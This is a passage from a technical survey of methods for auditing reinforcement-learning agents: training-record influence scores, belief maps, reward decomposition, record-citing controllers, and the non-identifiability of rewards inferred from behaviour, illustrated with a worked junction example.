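The factor is 0.5 for a record of the detour and −0.5 for a record of the ledge, because making the ledge more likely makes the detour less likely. According to the scores, the ledge record from episode 3 did the most to make the detour more likely.

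We can check this by recomputing a single update. Based on the score, with a step size of 0.1, removing the episode 3 record should lower the log-probability of the detour by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The actual drop is 0.54, which takes the probability from 69% to 40%. With a step size of 0.5, the predicted drop is 3 and the actual drop is 2.1. Gradients describe small changes, so the scores become less accurate as the updates get larger.

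The record of the fall, (E, on, end, −10), has a score of 0 because the agent has only one action at E, so no update can change that action's probability. The penalty affects the choice at J only through the advantage stored with the earlier record. The score treats that advantage as fixed, so an auditor would have to trace it back to the underlying reward separately.

### Harmful records and the formation of a behaviour

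Hu and colleagues found that the records with the most negative scores for the return target had wrong advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid with holes in it, these records had positive estimates for moves away from the goal and negative ones for moves towards it. Compared with the true advantages, which they estimated by averaging over many trajectories, many of the harmful records' estimates had the wrong sign, and the errors were large.

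The researchers then removed records with negative scores and repeated the same round of training. This usually increased the agent's return, while removing a similar number of randomly chosen records usually lowered it. When they filtered the records in every round, the agent needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match standard PPO, depending on the task.

However, "harmful" has a narrow meaning here. At the start of a round, the return target and the training objective come from the same buffer and the same advantage estimates, so a record gets a negative score if it pushes the policy against the combined push of the whole buffer. At the junction, the return target gives the safe crossing a negative score because the fall outweighs it. But if nine out of ten crossings were safe, the ledge would return 8 on average, more than the detour's 6, and the "harmful" record would have pushed the agent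 towards the better route. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can become unreliable in rounds where standard PPO fails to improve, but argue that the combined signal is sound as long as the overall trend is upward.

Removing every record with a negative score also worked less well than removing some of them. In LunarLander, dropping an eighth of these records reduced the number of rounds needed by 28% on average, compared with 9% for dropping them all. The researchers say this is because the influence of a group of records isn't simply the sum of their individual influences, as with the two falls at the junction in the previous section.

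For the action target, they followed a simulated car as it learned to slow down when it was close behind another vehicle. The most influential records changed in three phases:

1. At first, they were records in which the car slowed down and had a positive advantage, or did something else and had a negative one. The traffic situation hardly mattered.
2. Later, the top records still had this pattern, but they came from situations similar to the target state, with the car close behind another.
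3. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and mainly noise, so the top records no longer had a clear theme.

To measure the change, the researchers calculated how much the scores differed between similar records. The differences were large in the first phase, fell sharply in the second and stayed low in the third. The same phases appeared in Acrobot. An auditor who scores only the last round before deployment will therefore probably find noise, even if the agent's behaviour is firmly established. The informative rounds come earlier, and scoring them requires the network's weights from those rounds as well as the records.

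### Influence over several rounds

A local score can also have the opposite sign to a record's long-term effect. *RL-IF* gives two LunarLander examples in which records that steadied the spacecraft looked harmful over a short period but improved the agent's later behaviour. Local scores tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

To capture long-term effects, the paper defines influence by a removal test over many rounds:

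$$\text{RL-LOO}(z; f) = f(\tilde\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta).$$

The weights $\theta$ are the agent's weights at the end of training, and $\tilde\theta_{-z}$ are the weights it would have had if one update had left out record $z$ and training, including the collection of new records, had continued from there. The target is the negative of the return stand-in, so a negative value means that removing the record would help.

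The RL-IF score estimates this value without retraining. It follows $\Delta$, the shift in the weights caused by giving the record slightly less weight. The shift starts as the record's own gradient multiplied by the step size $\eta$ and divided by the batch size $b$. Each update in a later round then changes it according to

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \Big(I - \frac{\eta}{b}H\Big)\Delta_{\text{previous}} + B\,\Delta_{\text{start of round}}.$$

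The first term is the *optimisation effect*. A small change in the weights changes the update even on the same data, and the matrix $H$ of second derivatives describes by how much. The second term is the *sampling effect*. The policy at the start of the round collects that round's records, so a shift in that policy changes which records the agent is likely to see. $B$ uses the gradients of the draws' probabilities, because the individual random draws have no gradient. The final score is the product of the last $\Delta$ and the target's gradient.

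The sampling effect can be large at the junction. After the update with a step size of 0.1, the PPO agent takes the ledge on about 31 of every 100 visits. Without the episode 3 record, it would take the ledge on about 60, so the next buffer would contain almost twice as many crossings.

### How well the scores predict retraining

*RL-IF* compares the scores with actual retraining on two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. The researchers drew 100 random groups of 4,096 records and retrained 32 times without each group, with the agent collecting new records as its policy changed. They then compared each group's summed scores with the average effect of removing it. For FrozenLake, they instead used 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects of removing individual records. The robot rows give rank correlations and the FrozenLake row gives linear correlations, for which the highest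 possible value is 1.

| Task | Local score | RL-IF, optimisation effect only | RL-IF, both effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.055 | 0.191 | 0.192 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.138 | 0.218 | 0.218 |
| FrozenLake | 0.538 | 0.461 | 0.687 |

RL-IF did better than the local score on both robots, but its rank correlations were only about 0.2, which means that its scores account for just 4% or 5% of the variation in the ranking of the groups. Some of the mismatch probably comes from noise in the retraining results, even after averaging over 32 runs. The tests also covered only two rounds, while the paper's full training runs for these robots had 500.

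Including the sampling effect made almost no difference for the robots. The paper concludes that the optimisation effect alone is often a good approximation, supported by a mathematical bound that applies when the step sizes shrink over time. In FrozenLake, however, the full version did best. The optimisation-only version scored below the local method there, but the uncertainty in both scores was too large to rank them. The paper does not establish when the sampling effect becomes dominant.

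The choice of optimiser may also have lowered the robots' correlations. The RL-IF formula assumes plain gradient descent, but the researchers trained both robots with Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight using past gradients. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this mismatch in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, using supervised learning with AdamW, a variant of Adam. For a GPT-2 language model at the lowest learning rate they tried, matching the formula to the optimiser raised the rank correlation with actual removal from 0.480 to 0.842. For an image classifier at a high learning rate, the rise was only from 0.015 to 0.090. They also found that errors grow with the amount of training that follows the removed example, which makes it harder to trace a behaviour back to early experience.

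Despite the low correlations, the scores are useful for improving training. *RL-IF* filtered out harmful records over windows of up to five rounds and needed 42.8% less new data on average to match standard PPO. On Ant, the peak return was 1,643, compared with 862 for local filtering and 734 for standard training. Calculating the scores and training again on the filtered data made each round take 62% to 128% longer.

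Filtering can improve training even when the ranking of records is noisy, because the removed records only have to be harmful on balance. Explaining a single decision requires identifying the right records, so these training gains are weak evidence that the scores can explain a decision.

### Training with masks

Hiraoka and colleagues take a different approach that requires a change to training itself. Their method, called PIToD, builds on an earlier version by Hiraoka, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2023), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for Your Agent?*. It gives each experience $e_i$ a random mask $m_i$ of zeros and ones, which switches off about half of the network whenever the agent trains on that experience. The flipped mask, $w_i = 1 - m_i$, switches on only the other half, which the experience has never updated directly. The influence of the experience on a performance measure $L$ is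 then

$$L(Q_{w_i}, \pi_{w_i}) - L(Q, \pi),$$

the difference between that half of the network and the whole. The agent needs no retraining, because training has already prepared a version without each experience. For the humanoid robot, the method took about one day instead of the estimated 462. In practice, all the experiences in a group of 5,000 share a mask, so the method can't identify a single record.

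The researchers checked whether the half that had trained on an experience handled it better than the half that hadn't. For the Q-values, the trained half did better on more than 90% of experiences in all four robot tasks. For the policy, the figure ranged from over 70% to over 90%, depending on the task. Guessing would give 50%. This is a modest test, since a network should normally do better on examples it has trained on. A comparison with retrained agents would show whether the estimated influences are accurate.

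They also used the method to repair agents that had learned badly. From ten training runs of Hopper, a one-legged robot, they took the two with the lowest returns and switched off the most harmful group of experiences. The average return rose from about 1,000 to over 3,000. Some of the harmful experiences showed the robot stumbling or falling. However, the method tries many half-networks and keeps the one with the highest return, so part of the gain might be unrelated to the experiences that network missed.

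The flipped half can also retain some of an experience's influence. Any two random halves share about half of their units, so what one experience teaches can spread through training on the others. The proof behind the method rules this out by assuming that each experience dominates its own half and that the influence of all the others is negligible, which is a strong assumption for a network that learns from hundreds of thousands of experiences. The complete network also chooses the actions during training, so an experience can still affect which records the agent collects later. The masks must be in place from the start of training, so the method doesn't work on an agent trained without them.

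### What an auditor can conclude about one decision

From the local scores at the junction, an auditor could say that training on the episode 3 record made the detour more likely in that round, and by roughly how much. The scores don't justify saying that the agent would otherwise have taken the ledge. Hu and colleagues themselves say that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation. RL-IF does estimate a counterfactual, but its published tests concern overall performance and not a particular action. The same applies to PIToD's repairs. (Other researchers estimate how records influence the estimated value of a policy, which is a separate question.)

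The target of an influence estimate must be a score for the action being explained, in the state where the agent chose it, because a record can improve the agent's return without affecting that action. To explain why the agent took the detour rather than the ledge, a suitable target would be the difference between the log-probabilities of those two actions.

Researchers could validate such a score by removing the records with the highest scores, retraining several agents that collect their own later data, and measuring how the probability of the action changes in the same state. They would also need to remove random groups of the same size for comparison. For small agents that keep their values in a table, exact replay could serve as a reference that takes less computation, although it leaves out the sampling effect. Hu and colleagues did not run this kind of test for the car that learned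 to slow down, so we don't know whether removing its highest-scoring records would have prevented the behaviour.

*RL-IF* reports that removing one record often changes the final policy so little that random variation between training runs hides the effect, so even a careful test may be unable to confirm a claim about a single record. For large agents, an auditor can therefore better support claims about groups of similar records, such as all the falls from the ledge, than a claim about one fall.

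## Storing expected outcomes and reward sources during learning

An influence score links a choice to earlier records but doesn't show what outcome the agent expected. The agent's only forecast is its Q-value, which merges every possible outcome into one number. Some researchers therefore store more information during learning so that people can later break that number down. Others build controllers that make each decision by looking up recorded cases.

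### Two routes with the same value

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue that nobody can use an agent's Q-values to recover what it expected to happen. In their example, an agent starts in state $s_0$, where one action leads to $s_1$ and the other to $s_2$. In each of those states, one action ends the episode with a reward of 2 and the other with a reward of 1. There are no other rewards and no discount.

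A fully trained agent gives both actions at $s_0$ a value of 2, so the starting state has a value of 2 whichever route the agent takes. Someone who sees only this value can't tell whether the agent expects to pass through $s_1$ or $s_2$. They also can't predict the agent's future from the behaviour of other agents with similar Q-values, since two agents with identical values could take different routes.

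As stated, the theorem rules out post hoc interpretation in any decision process with more than one optimal policy. The proof shows only that no method can recover the expected route from the value in every case. Some ties create no ambiguity. If two buttons open the same door, there are two optimal policies but only one expected outcome. Ambiguity can also arise without a tie. The ledge at the junction has a value of 0, which doesn't show whether the agent ever tried it.

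Someone with the whole Q-table and a map of the environment can follow the highest-valued action from state to state to see where the agent would go, except where actions tie. But this simulation shows what the agent would do now, which may differ from the outcomes that produced its Q-values during training.

### The belief map

The remedy that Yau and colleagues propose is to store those outcomes during training in an additional table, the *belief map* $\mathbf H$. For each state and action, it holds a list of the discounted visits that the agent can expect to make to every state-action pair from then on. Whenever Q-learning updates $Q(s,a)$, the software also makes the update

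$$\mathbf H(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf H(s,a) + \alpha\big(\mathbf 1_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf H(s',a^*) - \mathbf H(s,a)\big), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

$\mathbf 1_{s,a}$ is a list with a 1 for the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else. The rule has the same form as the Q-learning update, but it counts a visit instead of adding a reward. If the episode ends at $s'$, the term for the next state is 0.

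The belief map is *consistent* with the Q-values if multiplying the expected visits by their rewards gives the Q-value:

$$\sum_{x,u}\mathbf H(s,a)[x,u]\;R(x,u) = Q(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

The proof that this always holds is by induction. Both tables start at zero, so the condition is true before training. Suppose it is true before an update. Multiplying the new belief map by the rewards turns the counted visit into the reward $r$, the next state's map into $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, and the old map into the old Q-value. The result is the Q-learning rule, so the condition is still true after the update. Yau and colleagues prove the same result for two related algorithms, Monte Carlo control and double Q-learning.

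The proof assumes that each state-action pair always earns the same reward, but in the junction log "on" at E earned +10 once and −10 once. If that pair had a single entry, no one reward would fit both values, because the value of E would require −3.33 and the value of the ledge would require 0. A simple fix is to count safe crossings and falls separately. The six updates then give the following map, which omits visits to J because they earn nothing.

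| State and action | Arrivals by the detour (+6) | Safe crossings (+10) | Falls (−10) | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, on | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| J, detour | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| E, on | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| J, ledge | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The ledge's value is 0 because it combines a quarter of a safe crossing with a quarter of a fall. An action the agent had never tried would have a row of zeros instead.

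These entries aren't probabilities. The ledge always ended in a crossing or a fall, yet its two entries add up to only 0.5, because both tables started at zero and six updates moved them only part of the way. The word "belief" can also mislead, because the agent never consults the map and would behave the same way without it. But the map is an exact breakdown of the number the agent does use, so it is a better answer to "what outcome did the agent expect?" than a forecast by a separate model.

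### Blackjack, a balancing pole and a taxi

Yau and colleagues tested the belief map on blackjack, in which a player draws cards to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. Their simplified version allowed only "hit" (take a card) and "stick" (stop). They added four final states (bust, won, drew and lost) to give each state a fixed reward. The main agent trained for 500,000 games.

When the agent held a hand worth 10 against a dealer's 7, the map for "hit" showed it drawing until it reached a high total. The map peaked at 20, as expected when every face card counts as 10.

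An agent that learned from a small, fixed replay buffer played worse and stopped drawing cards too early. In a hand worth 7 against a dealer's 5, its belief map gave more weight to going bust after a hit than the well-trained agent's map did. This helps with debugging because it links the overly cautious play to a distorted forecast, which an engineer can compare with the records in the buffer.

The belief map and a forward simulation can also disagree for an agent that plays well. In Cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the simulation is deterministic, so repeating it from the same position always gives the same path. The belief map spread its visits over many more states. Yau and colleagues think this is because the agent saw each position only coarsely, as one of 162 possible states, so situations that developed differently looked the same to it. The simulation predicts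 the cart's path better, but the map describes what the Q-values were based on.

A user answers a contrastive question by subtracting the map for one action from the map for the other. In a taxi task, where the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination, this comparison revealed two equally good routes, an actual instance of the ambiguity in the theorem.

The map's size is a serious limitation. Cartpole has 162 states and two actions, so its Q-table has 324 values. A full belief map needs 324 entries for each value, or about 105,000 in total. Yau and colleagues suggest recording visits to concepts that people understand, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of visits to individual states.

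For larger problems, Yau and colleagues train a second neural network to estimate the map, but the guarantee no longer holds. Networks start with random weights, so the condition is already false before the first update. The inductive step would also be a problem, because each network generalises in its own way and an update for one state changes the estimates for others. In the taxi task, the network's maps looked similar to those from the table but were noticeably fuzzier. Yau and colleagues warn that with networks, a user could attribute the wrong intention to the agent.

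### Computing the belief map later from the training log

With a complete, ordered training log and the starting Q-table, exact replay can recompute the belief map along with the Q-values. Each update to the map uses only a logged transition, the step size, the discount and the current Q-table. This is an inference from the update rule and not a result from Yau and colleagues, who conclude that the information must be collected while the agent trains. Their theorem rules out recovering it from the Q-values, but it doesn't cover cases where the training log has been kept. The junction is one such case, since the map above was computed entirely from six records that contained no belief map.

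In practice, a complete log is hard to keep. If the agent drew its records from a replay buffer, the log must list every draw. The order of the updates also matters. If the junction agent had updated each step as it happened, the ledge's entry would contain a quarter of a safe crossing and no fall.

Ties between equally valued actions are a less obvious problem, because the Q-learning update is the same whichever action comes next, but the belief map follows only one of them. In the two-route example, the map would pass back visits to either $s_1$ or $s_2$ for a record that leads into $s_0$, so the replay needs the original tie-breaking rule or random seed. Even the original map would record an arbitrary choice by the software in this case, because the Q-learning update doesn't favour either route.

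A partial log can produce a plausible but false map. Suppose only episode 3 survives. Replaying it from zero gives the ledge a quarter of a fall and no safe crossings. If someone also saved the final Q-table, the consistency condition reveals the error, because the map implies a value of −2.5 and the stored value is 0. The gap of 2.5 is the contribution of the missing safe crossing. But the check can't identify what is missing, and it can miss the error if the missing outcomes cancel out.

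For neural networks, replaying the log is usually too unreliable for this purpose, so storing the extra information during training remains the practical choice.

### Separate values for each source of reward

A belief map is often more detailed than people need. *Reward decomposition*, which Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed in 2019, splits the reward into a few meaningful types. The software learns a separate value for each type $c$, and the values add up to the usual one:

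$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

The sum is correct only if every component assumes the same next action, namely the one with the highest total value.

At the junction, we could separate the reward for arriving from the penalty for falling. The detour then has 1.5 for arrivals and 0 for falls, while the ledge has 2.5 for arrivals and −2.5 for falls. So the agent avoids the ledge because of the falls, even though the ledge has the higher value for arrivals. This explanation is easy to understand and needs only one more table per type of reward, but it doesn't show where or when the agent would earn each reward. Yau and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary, since the software could split the Q-value by future state and by type of reward at once.

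The log must also record the source of each reward. The junction log doesn't, so nobody could compute these components from it alone. If an agent earns several rewards in one step and the log keeps only their sum, the individual rewards can't be recovered from it.

### Influence predictors

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, published in a journal version in 2025, leaves the agent as it is and trains separate models beside it. Each model, called an *influence predictor*, learns from the agent's transitions but receives only one type of reward. It estimates

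$$U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a'),$$

where $|r_c|$ is the size of the reward from source $c$, without its sign. A high value means that the source is strong near that state, whether it is a goal or a danger.

In the paper's main illustration, a robot goes down around a wall although the route up looks shorter. The user asks why it didn't go up. The agent's Q-values support only the answer that down has a higher value, which doesn't help someone who knows nothing about the robot's training. The method produces an explanation in three steps:

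1. It simulates the robot's route and the route that the user proposed.
2. It averages each predictor's values over the states on each route.
3. It finds the sources with clearly different averages and inserts their descriptions into a template.

The result is "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer." A user who reads this could block off the stairs to change the robot's behaviour. The designers wrote the template and the description of the stairs, so "fear" is only shorthand for a higher average.

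These averages also differ from what the agent expected. Each predictor assumes that the next action is the one with the highest value for its own reward source. For a danger, the predictor therefore estimates how much penalty an agent could collect if it tried to. A corridor that leads to our junction would score highly for falls because a fall is within reach, even though the agent would take the detour.

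In the simpler of the paper's two test environments, the predictors also had a much shorter horizon than the agent, with a discount of 0.5 compared with the agent's 0.99. A reward ten steps further away keeps about 90% of its value at 0.99 but about a thousandth at 0.5.

### How well the predictors matched the agent and helped people

The simpler environment was MiniGrid, in which an agent crosses a grid to a green square and loses a point for touching certain shapes. The researchers subtracted the danger predictor's output from the goal predictor's output and chose the action with the highest result. This choice matched the agent's action 72% of the time, and 83% of the time where the influences were stronger.

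The other environment, Crafter, is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It had 15 predictors for sources such as wood, diamonds and health. Over nine test runs, their combined values differed from the agent's own by about 3% on average. The match may be closer because these predictors used PPO and learned the value of the agent's actual behaviour. Even so, they picked the agent's action only 73% of the time. This is possible because two sets of values can be almost equal along a path and still rank the available actions differently.

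The MiniGrid user study had 81 participants in four groups. Each person predicted the agent's direction in three episodes. The researchers chose the dangerous shape after each person's first prediction so that the prediction was always wrong, then kept the same shape. The Crafter study had 96 participants in three groups. It replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones (zombies became ducks, for example) so that people couldn't rely on experience with Minecraft.

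| Explanation | MiniGrid: both later predictions correct | Crafter: prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
| Influence predictors | 86% | 72% |
| The agent's values as numbers | 67% | 28% |
| Heatmap of the agent's values | 63% | – |
| None | 55% | 34% |

In MiniGrid, the influence-based explanations did significantly better than no explanation, but their advantage over the numbers and the heatmap was not statistically significant. Participants rated them easier to understand than either, but didn't give them the highest score for trust.

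In Crafter, the improvement was large and significant. However, the correct answer depended on the source with the highest influence, and the explanations listed the strongest sources, while the other groups had no comparable information. The study therefore shows that people could understand and apply the predictors' output, but it is weaker evidence that this output matched the agent's real reasons. One participant who answered every question correctly still complained of not knowing the agent's goal.

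The predictors never affect the agent's actions, so in principle someone could train them later on a saved log. As with reward decomposition, this would work only if the log identified the source of each reward. The explanation step also needs a simulator, because the route the user proposes may not be in the log.

### Controllers that decide by citing records

The methods described so far add explanations to an agent that would act the same way without them. In *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023) instead build a controller that must consult stored examples to choose an action. Their motivation is medicine, where a doctor may want to see the earlier patients whose outcomes a recommendation is based on.

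The *Accountable Offline Controller* learns from a fixed log, which serves as its *corpus* of examples. First, a neural network learns to convert each situation, together with its history and a possible action, into a short list of numbers, $b$. It learns these lists in such a way that a simple linear formula can predict the later return, $v$, from them. To make a decision, the controller then works as follows:

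1. It draws 100 possible actions at random and computes $b$ for each.
2. For each action, it searches for a small group of stored examples whose lists surround the new one as tightly as possible.
3. It finds weights $w_c$, adding up to 1, with which the examples reproduce the new list: $b \approx \sum_c w_c b_c$.
4. It applies the same weights to the returns that followed those examples, $\hat v = \sum_c w_c v_c$, which gives the estimated value of the action.
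5. It discards the half of the actions that the examples reproduce least accurately, and takes the remaining action with the highest estimate.

The formula from $b$ to $v$ is linear, so the weights that reproduce the list also reproduce the network's prediction, provided that the network predicts the stored returns accurately. An auditor can list the examples with their weights and outcomes, then recalculate the estimate by hand. The estimate is built from these records, so this part of the explanation needs no separate test of faithfulness.

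The controller needed to discard poorly supported actions to perform well. On a pendulum-balancing task, where scores closer to 0 are better, it scored −1.25 when it kept the best-supported half of the actions and −853 when it kept them all.

The choice of records also affected the controller's behaviour. In a maze with two good routes, the controller used the upper gate in 42 of 100 runs. It used that gate in 76 runs when the records contained four copies of each trajectory from an expert who used it, and in 17 runs when they contained only a quarter of those trajectories.

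The citations can mislead at the junction, J. Episodes 2 and 3 have the same state, action and history there, so the network gives them identical lists. Any split of the weights between them reproduces the ledge perfectly, and the estimated value could be anything from −10 to +10. The controller might cite only the safe crossing, or only the fall. Sun and colleagues warn that similar patients can respond differently to the same treatment, and advise caution when the cited examples' outcomes vary widely, but a reader won't see that variation if the controller cites only one of the two conflicting records.

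### The price in performance and scope

In simpler tasks, the controller performed about as well as methods whose decisions people can't trace. The pendulum scores below come from a version of the task that mixed two systems with opposite controls. Higher scores are better in LunarLander and in BipedalWalker, a task with a two-legged walking robot.

| Task and number of records | Accountable controller | Best black-box method | Best nearest-neighbour method |
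|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 100,000 | −1.39 | −1.5 | −557 |
| Pendulum, 600,000 | −0.6 | −1.41 | −513 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 | 101 | 92 | −42 |
| LunarLander, 1 million | 254 | 255 | −31 |
| BipedalWalker, 1 million | −90 | 209 | −110 |

Nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the most similar recorded cases, are just as traceable but failed on all three tasks. The accountable controller also failed on the walking robot, because each action consists of four numbers and 100 random draws rarely include a good combination. When Sun and colleagues let a black-box imitation policy propose the actions, the score rose to 277, above the imitation policy's own 209. But the cited records then explain only why the controller chose one proposal over another, not why the black-box policy proposed those actions.

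The controller also needs more than one or two records to make a decision. On the pendulum task, it scored −671 when it could use only the nearest record, −510 with ten, and −1.25 with twenty. A doctor choosing a treatment could review up to twenty records per decision, but an engineer auditing thousands of steps could not. The search also takes up to 10 seconds per step, which is far too slow for driving a car.

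The most realistic test used records of more than 6,000 hospital patients and a single yes-or-no decision about oxygen therapy. The log contained no rewards, so a variant of the controller imitated the doctors by combining their recorded decisions. It was about as accurate as a neural network. When the cited patients had received different treatments, this marked the case as borderline, and a doctor should check it. The test measured agreement with the doctors' decisions, so it doesn't show whether the recommendations would have helped patients.

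Even in these simpler tasks, part of the controller remains unexplained. A neural network determines which records count as similar, and it learned this from the whole corpus. Removing a record that the controller never cites and retraining the network could therefore change which examples are chosen. The citations accurately describe the final calculation, but they don't list every experience that shaped the decision.

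## Why the same records fit more than one goal

Even an exact breakdown of a Q-value into expected outcomes doesn't identify the goal an agent is pursuing. Some logs, like the hospital records in the previous section, contain no rewards, so an observer has to infer the goal from behaviour. Other logs contain the rewards that trained the agent, but the agent may have learned to pursue something else that earned the same rewards during training.

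### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of working out a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the behaviour is optimal and describe the set of all rewards that would make it so. If the reward depends only on the state, the condition is short. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives it from the definition of an optimal action. In every state $s$, the agent's action $\pi(s)$ must satisfy

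$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,V^{\pi}(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V^{\pi}(s') \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

where $V^{\pi}(s')$ is the average return from $s'$ onwards. In other words, no other action may lead to better next states on average. For an agent that takes the detour at J, this means only that D must be worth at least as much as E.

Values of 6 for D and 0 for E meet the condition, but so do 1 and 0, or −5 and −50. A reward of zero everywhere also meets it, because every state is then worth 0 and the two sides are equal. For the same reason, a zero reward fits any behaviour, including that of an agent that always takes the ledge.

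An algorithm therefore needs an extra rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. The earliest methods looked for the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, according to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). This rule excludes the zero reward, but researchers supplied it themselves rather than inferring it from the behaviour.

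### Different rewards with the same totals

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one such change. Another is *potential shaping*:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potential $\Phi$ must be 0 where an episode ends and can be any number in every other state. Engineers use shaping to give an agent extra guidance while it learns.

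In the junction log, let $\Phi$ be 0 at J, 4 at D, −3 at E and 0 at the end. The discount is 1, so the reward for the detour becomes 0 + 4 − 0 = 4, and the reward for the step from D becomes 6 + 0 − 4 = 2. The other records change in the same way.

| Episode | Logged rewards | Total | Shaped rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: detour, safe arrival | 0, +6 | 6 | +4, +2 | 6 |
| 2: ledge, safe crossing | 0, +10 | 10 | −3, +13 | 10 |
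| 3: ledge, fall | 0, −10 | −10 | −3, −7 | −10 |

All six shaped rewards differ from the logged ones, but the totals are the same. The formula adds a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain, and both are 0. Someone who read the shaped rewards would think the designers rewarded the detour for its own sake and penalised stepping onto the ledge, but the logged rewards do neither.

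The guarantee covers the best policy, but not what an agent has learned partway through training. With a potential of 8 at E and 0 everywhere else, the same six updates would leave the ledge at 2 and the detour at 1.5, so the agent would take the ledge. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that shaping has the same effect on learning as different starting values. Our agent would also end up with 2 and 1.5 if it received the original rewards but started with Q(E, on) at 8. An observer who saw only the agent's actions as it learned couldn't tell whether its rewards had been shaped or it had started with different values.

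### What more data would settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much would remain unknown about a reward even with unlimited data. A reward is *partially identifiable* if the data narrow it down to a set of functions but not to a single one. The table gives some of their results for one fixed environment. A "noisy" agent or judge sometimes picks the worse option, but less often when the difference between the options is large.

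| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that the data can't reveal |
|---|---|
| Total reward of every possible episode | Potential shaping with a potential of 0 at the start; any change to steps the agent can't reach |
| A noisy agent's choices in every state | Any potential shaping; moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average |
| An optimal agent's choices in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
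| Recorded episodes of an optimal agent | The same, plus most changes in states the agent never visits |
| A noisy judge's comparisons between pieces of episodes | Only changes to impossible steps |

How often an agent makes a mistake shows how much worse that action is than the best one, while an optimal agent's choices show only which actions are best. This extra information depends on the mistakes following the assumed pattern exactly, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people's mistakes rarely do.

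Moving reward between results can even reverse a goal. Suppose we split "end" into "crossed" and "fallen", each of which follows E half the time. With the logged rewards of +10 for crossing and −10 for falling, the ledge is worth 0 on average. If we swap the two rewards, the goal is to fall, but the ledge is still worth 0 and the detour 6. An agent trained on either reward would take the detour, so observing it at this junction, however many times, would not show which reward it was trained on.

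Either reward is enough to predict the agent's behaviour at this junction. Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity in most kinds of data is harmless if the inferred reward is used to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. Comparisons by a judge who never makes mistakes are an exception. They rank outcomes without showing how much better one is than another, which isn't enough to find an optimal policy when outcomes depend on chance.

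The ambiguity matters once the environment changes. If someone installs a railing that makes every crossing safe, the ledge is worth +10 under the original reward and −10 under the swapped one, so the best route depends on which reward is used. Skalse and colleagues prove this more generally. When a reward can depend on the next state, as it does here, data that cannot rule out this kind of swap put essentially no constraint on the average reward of any action whose results have changed.

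Observing the agent in several environments could reduce this ambiguity, as the railing example suggests. Skalse and colleagues recommend it because most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar questions unanswered. It would rule out the swapped reward but not potential shaping, which preserves the best policy in every environment.

Behaviour under different discounts can reveal shaping, because the formula contains $\gamma$ and the potentials cancel only at the discount they were designed for. With the potential of 8 at E, the step onto the ledge earns +8 and the next step earns −8 on average. At a discount of 1, these add up to 0, less than the detour's 6. At 0.5, the ledge is worth 8 − 4 = 4 and the detour 3, so a fully trained agent would take the ledge. With the original rewards, it would still take the detour, which is worth 3 while the ledge is worth 0.

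Both remedies are hard to apply to a finished agent. The discount affects an agent during training, so an auditor would need newly trained agents to vary it. An auditor can move the agent to a new environment, but the inference assumes that the agent acts optimally there too. The junction agent has no records of the railing, so it would keep taking the detour whatever its goal.

### Separating goals from planning errors

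Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that behaviour is optimal. They studied how to infer human preferences, but their argument applies to any agent whose rationality is unknown. They describe an agent as a pair consisting of a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it. Each of the following pairs produces the detour at J.

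| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest expected return | The logged rewards |
| Takes the action with the lowest expected return | The logged rewards with their signs reversed |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the detour whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere |

The last row shows that any reward can fit any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. This is true even if the observer knows the complete policy, so more observations wouldn't help.

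The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, and this takes very little extra code. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The last two pairs in the table can be built from the policy with very little extra code, so they are about as simple as a pair can be.
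3. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs, so the opposite goal is about as simple as the true one.
4. A sensible explanation has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. The policy doesn't contain this information, so a sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones.

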